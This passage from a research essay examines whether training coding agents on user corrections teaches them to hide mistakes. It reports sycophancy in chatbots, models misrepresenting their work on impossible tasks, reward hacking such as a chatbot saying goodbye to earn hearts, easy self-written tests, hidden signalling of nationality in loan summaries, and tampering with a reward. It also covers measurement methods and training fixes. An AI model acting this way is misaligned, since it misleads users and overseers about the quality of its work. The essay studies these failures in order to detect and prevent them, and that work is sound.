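In training on real corrections, the person who reacts to the model's work also has to live with the result. In none of the four experiments did the raters have to do so, and each experiment also differs from such training in other ways.

| Study | Source of the reward | Main difference from training on real corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A language model playing the user | The simulated user rates a short conversation and never turns up for the booking |
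| Wen and colleagues | A reward model, or two simple tests | People judged the finished models but supplied no feedback during the programming model's training, and nobody needed the work |
| Højmark and colleagues | OpenAI's automatic graders | The grader and the user are separate, and the experimenters planted the conflict between them |
| Google | A penalty that reached the written reasoning | The penalty fell on the model's words about its shortcuts, not on work that a user had inspected |

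Some of these differences make the problem look worse in the experiments than it would be in real use. Many customers would complain about a missing booking, and if the developer linked the complaint to the conversation, the model would get much less reward for the lie. A complaint in the user's own words would also give the developer more information than a rating.

Other differences suggest that real corrections could be easier to exploit. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew their only job was to decide whether a program was right, and they earned $9 for a confident correct verdict but $1 for a confident wrong one. They still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Users of a coding agent rarely have such an incentive to look for faults.

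## How close is the comparison with sycophancy?

Defect counts aren't available for agents trained on user corrections, so the closest real-world evidence comes from chatbots. OpenAI and Meta both trained chatbots on ordinary users' reactions, and in both cases users responded well to models that had become worse in other ways. OpenAI's problem was sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful.

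### How a preference becomes a habit

Sycophancy can arise when people prefer answers that agree with them and training rewards whatever people prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in human choices that Anthropic had gathered for training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

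The team also wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. Anthropic's Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception over a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the misconception was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the correct answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these misconceptions themselves, so a preference for answers they agreed with can't explain their mistakes. Well-written falsehoods persuaded them, as an agent's confident report might persuade a programmer.

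Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens such a tendency. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of answer y to request x to

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. If a share p of the original answers agree with a user's false belief, that share changes by

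p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is its average over the others, and Z is its average over all answers. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers get a reward of 1 while corrections get 0.5. With β at 2, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.7%.

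Strong training can have the opposite effect to weak training. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers receives a reward of 3 and the rest receive nothing, while every correction receives 0.5. Corrections have the higher average reward, so weak training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces the share of agreement, from 30% to 29.7%. Strong training (β = 2) raises it to 87%, because it gives much more weight to the few agreeing answers with high rewards. A short trial of a new reward may therefore give false reassurance.

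How strongly people prefer agreement depends on who is choosing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap was 1.5 points. Agreement is often appropriate, so cases where the user is wrong are more revealing. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but the annotators in the five-country dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users, like the people whose corrections would train an agent.

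Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of their training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were small and learned from fixed datasets, so live reactions could have a larger effect, but a model's sycophancy doesn't by itself show that user approval caused it.

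Users tend to reward sycophancy. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust, and were more likely to want to use it again. According to Lee's summary of the version later published in *Science* (*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, 2026), people asked to judge a stranger's conduct endorsed it 39% of the time, and the 11 models tested did so 49 percentage points more often.

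### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such a model reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

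The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. Another was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't report training the model again without the ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

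OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Scores on fixed test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's live tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so they partly repeated the signal the company had just trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user signals.

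Afterwards, OpenAI added such tests and said it would block a release over problems like deception or unreliability, even if live tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

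For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on test conversations fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early live tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gives slightly more replies that are too discouraging.

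### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), with three models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' reactions. The team used the heart, or "Love reaction", that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week.

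The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts varied. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

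| | Weight on hearts: 0 | Weight on hearts: 0.1 | Weight on hearts: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. With the higher weight, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart.

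The goodbyes were the most obvious symptom, but they probably account for little of the gain in hearts. At these rates, the higher weight adds about 20,800 goodbyes and 280 hearts per million replies. If each goodbye doubles the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes add only about 21 of those 280 hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

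Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the model with the lower weight, but its rate of goodbyes almost tripled. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team suggests that ending conversations may please users in the short term but reduce their long-term engagement. It also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users' behaviour determines what this kind of reward encourages, so developers may not know what they are teaching a model until it has learned it.

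### Where the two problems differ

Sycophancy and hidden mistakes have the same basic cause. Training treats a person's approval as a measure of the work's quality, and the model can gain approval without improving the work. But the circumstances are different.

| | Sycophantic chatbot | Agent that hides mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can check | The whole answer, though not always whether it is true | The result and the agent's report, but rarely every step |
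| Why the user approves | The answer is pleasant, or the user already believes it | The user doesn't know about the fault |
| When the error surfaces | Flattery shows at once, but bad advice may never come to light | A crash shows at once, but a silent defect can take months |
| What the model does | It writes text, which the user can ignore | It changes files and runs commands, so a fault takes effect even if nobody reads the report |
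| What earns the reward | Usually praise | Often the absence of a complaint |

The reason a user approves of an answer affects which remedies could work. A user who likes hearing that a quarrel was their friend's fault may reject a more honest answer even when they have all the facts. The programmer who accepted the password-reset link, however, would have objected if the agent had pointed out its defect. Better information should therefore help more with hidden mistakes than with sycophancy, provided someone can supply it.

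Rewarding praise also encourages different behaviour from rewarding silence. Only one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so a chatbot has to stand out to earn one. An agent that loses reward for each correction does best when the user sees nothing to correct. Meta's chatbot asked fewer clarifying questions, probably because questions prolong a conversation and users tend to give hearts at the end. Cursor's Composer asked more, because a question carried no penalty and a risky edit might.

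Praise-seeking can be easy to notice because every user sees the gushing tone. That helps explain how OpenAI noticed its sycophancy problem within days. An agent that avoids complaints by hiding mistakes shows no such obvious sign, and its users have no particular reason to compare their experiences.

The two problems can overlap. Suppose the programmer believes that customers aren't getting reset emails because the mail service is slow, when the shop's code is misspelling their addresses. An agent that accepts the wrong diagnosis might lengthen the waiting time and report the problem fixed. The programmer is unlikely to correct the agent, because the change fits what they believed. An agent that knows more about the user could be more likely to accept the user's mistake. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised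 inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Are agents less exposed or more?

The argument that agents are less exposed is that their code can be tested by running it. Flattery can't make a failing test pass, and most people who ask for a working checkout page will complain if they can't pay. Shapira and colleagues point out that when tests determine the reward, a tendency to reward bad answers is best understood as a fault in the tests. Developers can fix a test more easily than they can change what millions of users like.

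Tests don't remove the problem, however, because they cover only what somebody thought to check, and a model can learn sycophancy elsewhere. OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, went through a final stage of training on rewards that a program could verify. During that stage, its rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The study doesn't show why, but the increase is a reason not to assume that checkable rewards make a model less likely to agree with users.

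The opposite case starts from how little users see of a long task. Someone who returns after three hours to 14 changed files depends heavily on the agent's summary, and the agent has far more control over that summary than over whether the code works. OpenAI tested whether models report their work honestly by giving them tasks they couldn't complete. In coding tasks made impossible by obstacles such as missing network access, o3 misrepresented what it had done 47% of the time. In browsing tasks with broken tools, it did so 61% of the time. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure, the rates were 17% and 11%.

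These tests deliberately left the models nothing useful to report, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives rates for the tasks on which the company trains its models. An automated classifier checked whether the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On the same set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of those by the newer Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher, but the decrease is encouraging. The classifier could also compare the report with a record of the model's actions, and few users would read that record.

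The risk that a model learns to hide mistakes depends more on the task than on whether the model is a chatbot or an agent. A broken payment button is hard to hide from a user. But a security flaw in working code, or a check that the agent claims to have run but didn't, is much easier to hide than anything a chatbot might get wrong about a quarrel with a friend.

### What the analogy can predict

Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to any behaviour that can be marked as present or absent, so it can describe unnoticed mistakes as well as agreement. For the invented hard tasks in the earlier selection model, it also predicts that silent mistakes become more common, because they receive a higher average reward than the rest of the work.

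The chatbot cases add evidence that this can happen in real systems. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 on a reaction that almost nobody gives was enough to measurably change a large model's behaviour. At OpenAI, a model passed live tests, but the company withdrew it days later. A reward for fewer corrections would very likely have some unwanted effects on a coding agent.

Results on sycophancy can't reliably predict the size of those effects. Even for sycophancy, the results vary with the model and the people who supply the feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that training against the same reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. A correction also tends to carry more information about quality than a heart reaction does. Users often have a good reason to undo an edit, so training on a reward based on their reactions will remove many real mistakes.

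The prediction is strongest for how an agent describes its work. Meta's model mainly learned a new tone, which is very easy for a model to change, and a coding agent could just as easily learn to sound more certain or leave out a failed check. Learning to write code whose defects escape notice is a bigger step, but training produced that too in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

The comparison with sycophancy is least reassuring about whether the problem can be fixed. OpenAI could train against sycophancy because a grader can usually recognise flattery by reading the conversation. A grader that read only the conversation about the password reset would see that the customer was satisfied and miss the agent's mistake.

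## How can a developer tell fewer mistakes from fewer noticed mistakes?

The correction rate can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because users notice fewer of them, so the developer has to compare it with a separate measure of errors. The agent must not be able to influence that measure by how it presents its work, which rules out asking users whether they are satisfied. The developer also must not train the agent on the measure, because a model can learn to score well on whatever earns it a reward without making fewer mistakes. Using the measure to choose which checkpoint to release creates a weaker form of the same problem.

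### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct test is to have someone other than the user check randomly chosen tasks from before and after training. In the correction-rate example, the original agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong and has two possible successors. Agent A makes half as many mistakes, while Agent B's users notice 20% of its mistakes instead of 50%. Suppose each of the three agents has done 1,000 tasks.

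| | Before training | A: errors halve | B: only noticing falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in 1,000 tasks | 140 | 95 | 80 |
| Errors expected in 200 random tasks | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| How many of those errors users had corrected | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Errors expected in 200 tasks without a correction | 23 | 11 | 35 |

If users were as observant as before, a fall to 80 corrections would mean an error rate of 6.7%, or about 13 errors in a sample of 200. If a review finds 40 errors instead, users must have caught a smaller share of them than before. Under A, corrections fall to 95, which predicts 20 errors in the sample, and reviewers should find that many.

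Chance affects any sample. The standard error of the difference between two error rates, e₁ and e₂, with n reviewed tasks per version is

SE = √( e₁(1 − e₁)/n + e₂(1 − e₂)/n )

For A, the standard error is √(0.16/200 + 0.09/200), or about 0.035. The expected difference of 0.10 is 2.8 times as large, so the review would give a statistically significant result about 80% of the time. With 50 tasks per version, the standard error doubles to 0.071, and the review would miss the halving of errors about 70% of the time. To detect a smaller fall, from 20% to 18%, 80% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 tasks per version.

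The formula assumes the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from 40 users, five from each, and errors in the same user's tasks had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise to 0.047. Taking one task per user avoids this correlation.

Reviewers with little time can check only the tasks that users left uncorrected. The number of errors in these tasks falls under A and rises under B (last row of the table). This check measures unnoticed mistakes directly, but it doesn't give the overall error rate.

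The reviews mainly require skilled labour. Dong estimates up to a day per example in a large codebase, so 400 reviews could take one person more than a year and a half.

Reviewers can also be misled. Suppose they catch 80% of errors before training, or 32 of the 40. If B's errors are also harder for reviewers to spot and they catch only 40% after training, they find 16, the same number they would find under A if they still caught 80%. Reviewers should therefore judge the code before reading the agent's summary, without knowing which version did the work or how the user reacted.

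A developer could adapt the design of *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents. It uses 40 pairs of fixes. Each pair has one fix that the project merged and one that it rejected, both from the same agent and project. A judge compares the two blind and records which one it would merge. The judge also separately marks each description as accurate, vague or overclaiming. If a new checkpoint's code were no better but more of its descriptions overclaimed, that would point towards fewer noticed mistakes rather than fewer mistakes.

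### Planting defects

A developer can measure how often users notice mistakes by planting known faults in the agent's work and counting how many of them users correct. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, using a working code-completion tool with 55 students on a first-year programming course. The tool occasionally suggested a planted line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed far more of these checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts everything also accepts the planted lines. Still, a high acceptance rate can be a sign that users check little.

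To compare two versions of an agent, the developer should plant the same defects in both, because the noticing rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory depended heavily on the defect. Each version should also write its own summary of the faulty change. Otherwise the test measures users' general alertness and misses any effect of how the new version presents its work. About 36 planted defects per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the noticing rate from 50% to 20%, but detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take nearly 1,600 per version.

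The method requires deception. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell the students about the wrong suggestions beforehand, and an ethics board approved this. A company that did the same to paying customers would risk leaving a fault in their products, so it would need volunteers or its own staff, and a reliable way to remove every fault afterwards. Volunteers and staff may check more carefully than ordinary users, especially once they suspect a test. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed one of the first three tasks, suspected a trap in the questions, and checked the rest more thoroughly.

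Participants in the same study spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An editor could record such pauses as a possible indicator of whether users are checking for mistakes, without deceiving anyone. But a pause can also mean that the user has stepped away, so pauses are useful only for comparing large groups.

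### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are checks that the agent never sees and that are not used in its training. The developer runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same prepared tasks and compares how often their work passes. Each run costs little, and the agent's summary doesn't affect the result.

Faults that nobody thought to test for still get through. Of the 170 insecure but passing results that Bai and colleagues confirmed, 48% were omissions, in which the agent left out a protection that the code needed. In one of their examples, an agent left a dangerous command in place, but the available tests used only harmless inputs. Some of the systems they studied used a second AI agent as a reviewer, which also let insecure code through. The study collected only failures that had survived the whole process, so it doesn't show how many the reviewers stopped. An AI reviewer built on the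 same model as the programmer may miss the same faults.

Cursor uses evaluations that don't depend on live user reactions. Besides the tests for ambiguous requests and overeager editing, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists one for the quality of code and comments and one for how the agent handles interruptions and feedback mid-task. Cursor also keeps its main test set relevant by replacing it with harder tasks, and the median task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first. Comparisons between old and new checkpoints therefore have to use the same version of the set.

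Hidden tests become less independent with use. If a company runs them on several checkpoints a day and releases only the checkpoints that pass, it gradually selects for models that do well on those particular tests. A second set of tests that plays no part in release decisions would give a fairer comparison.

### Waiting for reverts and bug reports

Later repairs show which mistakes mattered in practice, but they are rare, slow and hard to attribute. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, a later change labelled as a fix touched one of the same files. People and a language model then checked these candidate fixes and found that only 4.5% of the pull requests had one that repaired the agent's work. A developer who counted every candidate fix would mostly be counting unrelated work.

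At a base rate of 4.5%, a developer needs about 1,000 merged changes per version to detect a halving of that rate with 80% reliability. Half of the month's fixes arrived in the first week, so a developer could get an early estimate, but at four releases a day, 28 newer checkpoints would exist by then. A log of users' own edits would also miss the 69.6% of verified fixes that the same agent opened.

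Reverts, which undo a change completely, are easier to count. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that within 90 days, projects had reverted 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from the agent Devin and 11.5% of those by people. Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages, which misses cases where somebody rewrote the code without calling it a revert. The search covered commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so it may also have counted reverts of other people's work. Developers chose which agent to use for each job, so the figures don't rank the agents by skill.

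The choice of measure can decide the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. When each line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. Only three did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, and randomly shuffled labels produced as many. A developer should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, because it is otherwise too easy to find one that favours the new model.

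All of these counts leave out defects that nobody has found, such as the reset link that works twice.

### Signs to track between checkpoints

Full reviews take too long to do for every release, but software can continuously track some changes in the agent's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues used this kind of tracking to discover that Composer had started asking questions instead of acting.

| Warning sign | What to count | Innocent explanation | How to check |
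|---|---|---|---|
| More clarifying questions | Questions per request | Users' requests have become vaguer | Ask reviewers whether the request already contained the answer |
| Fewer edits | Requests for a change that end without one | The agent has stopped making unwanted edits | Give both versions the same requests |
| Longer summaries | Words per changed line of code | The tasks have become more complicated | Compare the agent's claims with the record of its actions |
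| Swallowed errors | Places where new code discards an error, per 1,000 lines | The project deliberately tolerates some failures | Cause the failure and see whether anyone is told |
| Gains mainly among less expert users | The fall in corrections at each skill level | Beginners have brought easier tasks | Review random tasks from each group |

The correction-rate formula implies that when an agent makes fewer mistakes, corrections fall most among the users who used to notice the most. In the laboratory, beginners noticed 16.7% of mistakes and advanced programmers noticed 57.1%. If both groups also correct 5% of sound work, cutting the agent's error rate from 20% to 10% should reduce corrections by about 1.2 per 100 tasks among beginners and 5.2 among advanced programmers. If corrections instead fall more among beginners, better code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

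These signs can help a developer decide where to spend limited reviewing time, for example on sessions where the summary got longer but the change didn't. None of them proves that an agent is hiding mistakes.

### What else changes the correction rate

Corrections can fall even if the agent hasn't changed. If users in the example came to trust it more and noticed only 30% of its mistakes, corrections would drop from 140 to 100.

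Users' trust in agents can change quickly. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, quotes a Cursor report in which the share of agents' changes committed without a separate manual acceptance rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter, *The Pulse*, reports the same finding as a rise from 10% to around 40% in a single month and links it to the release of two strong models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The accounts disagree about the timing, but either way, a before-and-after comparison across those months would have mixed up improvements in the agent with changes in its users' habits.

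The tasks that users give an agent also change. Cursor's usage index shows that the median pull request more than doubled in size after the first week of January, and larger changes are harder to write and to check. In other products, the tasks may become easier as new customers try simple things first. The mix of users also matters, because *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted more in the past.

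Interface changes alone can have large effects. Microsoft cut dismissals by 22% by changing the interface while keeping the same model. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta in which some engineers received AI-written fixes and a randomly chosen control group didn't. Showing the fixes to reviewers slowed code review substantially, so in a second trial Meta collapsed them on the reviewers' screens.

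The developer can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same weeks, with the same interface. General trust in AI, the difficulty of the work and the mix of users should then be about equal in both groups. Colleagues who share a codebase should get the same version, since otherwise one version's mistakes end up in the work of people using the other.

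Randomly assigning users shows that the new version caused the fall in corrections, but not that it made fewer errors. Even in a perfectly run trial, B would get 80 corrections and A would get 95, and the developer would still need to review a sample from each group to find out why B got fewer.

It also can't remove changes in user behaviour that the version itself causes. Users who find the new agent impressive may check it less, so they notice a smaller share of its mistakes. They may also give it harder jobs, which raises its error rate and could make a better model look worse. Running both versions on the same hidden tests compares their ability on equally hard jobs.

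Trials can also miss slow drift. Suppose each release raises the share of tasks with an unnoticed mistake by 0.1 percentage points. No practical trial would detect so small an increase, but at four releases a day the share would rise from 10% to 16% in 15 days, the full difference between the original agent and B. Keeping a small group of users on the version from before training would let the developer see the accumulated change.

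### Published evaluations

In late 2025, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* still called it an open question whether high acceptance of agents' pull requests means that projects maintain their quality. Several evaluations now pair acceptance with a later or separate measure, but none described here compares defects before and after training on user corrections.

GitHub's account of a new Copilot completion model comes fairly close to distinguishing the two. The acceptance rate rose by 12%, and the number of characters that users accepted and kept rose by 20%. GitHub also runs the model's code against tests, has a separate language model score it, and releases a model only if the improvements hold up in live A/B tests. Together, these results and checks make it unlikely that the model merely learned to offer short suggestions that users would readily accept. But GitHub doesn't report how many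 bugs the retained code contained.

Studies of public projects suggest that whether developers accept an agent's code is a poor indicator of the faults that automatic scanners find in it. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agents' attempts to reorganise Python code. Many of the merged changes introduced new code-quality warnings, often while removing old ones, and some added security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at pull requests that were accepted or rejected without comments, and concluded that their effect on code quality did not predict the outcome. It did find a difference for Codex, where 29.8% of the accepted changes added quality problems, compared with 46.6% of the rejected ones. Scanner warnings are also only a rough guide to real defects.

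Counting bug fixes comes closer to measuring actual mistakes. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' merged lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of people's. According to Scientific American, the DORA report, a survey of software teams, found that with more AI use, individual programmers seemed more effective, but teams more often had to roll back or patch releases. Neither study randomly assigned AI use, so part of the difference may come from which projects and teams use AI most.

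Cursor runs randomised comparisons of the software around its models. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe measuring quality in these trials by how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals and by whether a language model judges that the user's reply sounds satisfied. They treat a user who moves on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job. But users can also move on because they haven't noticed a mistake, as the programmer with the faulty reset link did when moving on to the email text. A blind review of a few hundred tasks from each group would show how often users miss mistakes in this way.

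## Which changes to training reduce the risk?

Hiding a mistake benefits an agent only if the reward doesn't reflect the mistake. A developer can therefore try to catch more mistakes before assigning the reward, which raises the noticing rate (d), or give corrections less weight in the reward. Cursor's fixes for broken tool calls and excess questions closed two loopholes that its engineers had already found. More general methods are meant to address mistakes that nobody has found yet, though most of the evidence for them comes from outside coding.

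### Judging work by its consequences

A programmer who accepts a reset link is predicting that it will work safely, and the agent's summary can influence that prediction. *RLHS* proposes replacing the prediction with a simulated outcome. The two ways of valuing the same work are

Foresight: Σ b(s) · U(s)

Hindsight: Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is its value to the user. The user's belief b(s) depends on what the agent tells them, while P(s) comes from a separate simulation of what happens next. Suppose a secure link is worth +10 and an insecure one −40. After reading a confident summary, the programmer might think the link is 95% likely to be secure and value it at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. Simulating a customer who opens the link twice would show that it is insecure and worth −40. A better summary can't raise the −40, provided the developer keeps the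 summary out of the simulation.

The team tested the idea on chatbots that advised shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A language model played the shoppers during training. One chatbot learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after a simulated purchase. The team then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots. True benefit is −1 if the shopper buys a product that fails their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

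| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

If users gave feedback immediately, a developer would see only the first row and couldn't tell from it that one chatbot is much worse.

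Hindsight feedback would help users notice a larger share of a coding agent's mistakes, and the developer could often run the code instead of imagining the result. But a simulation shows only the consequences it includes. In the shopping study, it had to show only a single fact, such as a television's resolution, whereas a shop's code can fail in thousands of ways.

Real outcomes don't have this limit, but they come too late for a training cycle as short as Cursor's. A bug report may also identify a broken function without showing which of the agent's steps broke it. A practical compromise is to turn the report into a new task, with a test for the fault, and have the current version of the agent attempt it. The data is then on-policy, and nobody has to decide how much to penalize the old session.

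### Keeping the judgement out of the agent's reach

When a task takes several steps, an agent can use an early step to influence how a later one is measured. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA* with an agent that wrote ten tests for a programming exercise and then wrote code that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but very easy tests, including sets in which every answer was the same, so that almost any code would pass.

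MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step separately. An overseer judges how useful a step is likely to be, and the agent earns nothing extra for what happens later. For example, an agent might earn 1 for writing either thorough or easy tests, then 0.5 for code checked by the thorough tests or 1 for code checked by the easy ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 2 rather than 1.5. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 1 either way, so the agent has no reason to make them easy. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as measured by thorough tests they hadn't seen.

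In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the agent to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed model then made from it, the agent again learned to signal nationality. They take this as a warning against hindsight feedback.

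The two findings are compatible because the outcome measure was sound in the shopping study, where shoppers wanted a product that met their requirement, but rewarded something the agent was forbidden to do in the loan task. The quality of hindsight feedback therefore depends on how the outcome is measured. "No bug report within a month" is a poor measure, since an agent can improve it by discarding error messages, and "the reset link fails on the second click" is much better.

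An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent faults within a single step, such as code that simply stores the expected answers or a reply that flatters the user. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

Decoupled approval addresses a different problem, in which an agent's action corrupts the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and the feedback makes only the action it asked about more or less likely.

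Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which deserves an approval of 0.5, or switch off the error display, which deserves 0 but adds 1 to the next approval the system records. In ordinary training, switching off the display scores 1 and useful work scores 0.5, so the agent learns to switch it off. With decoupling, if the agent carries out the switch-off half the time, both proposals gain 0.5 on average. Useful work then scores 1 and the switch-off scores 0.5, so the agent learns to do useful work.

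The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The reward was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. Approval came from a program that did not check for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
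| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent whose reward couldn't be altered also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so decoupling removed about as much tampering as possible. But most of the improvement came from rewarding the agent for approval one step at a time, as MONA does.

The guarantee requires tampering to affect all feedback equally. That might hold for an agent that puts a user in a good mood, but not for one that hides a particular mistake. A reset link that works once looks as good when the agent proposes it as it does in the finished code. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the approver can judge an action's long-term consequences, which the programmer couldn't do for the link.

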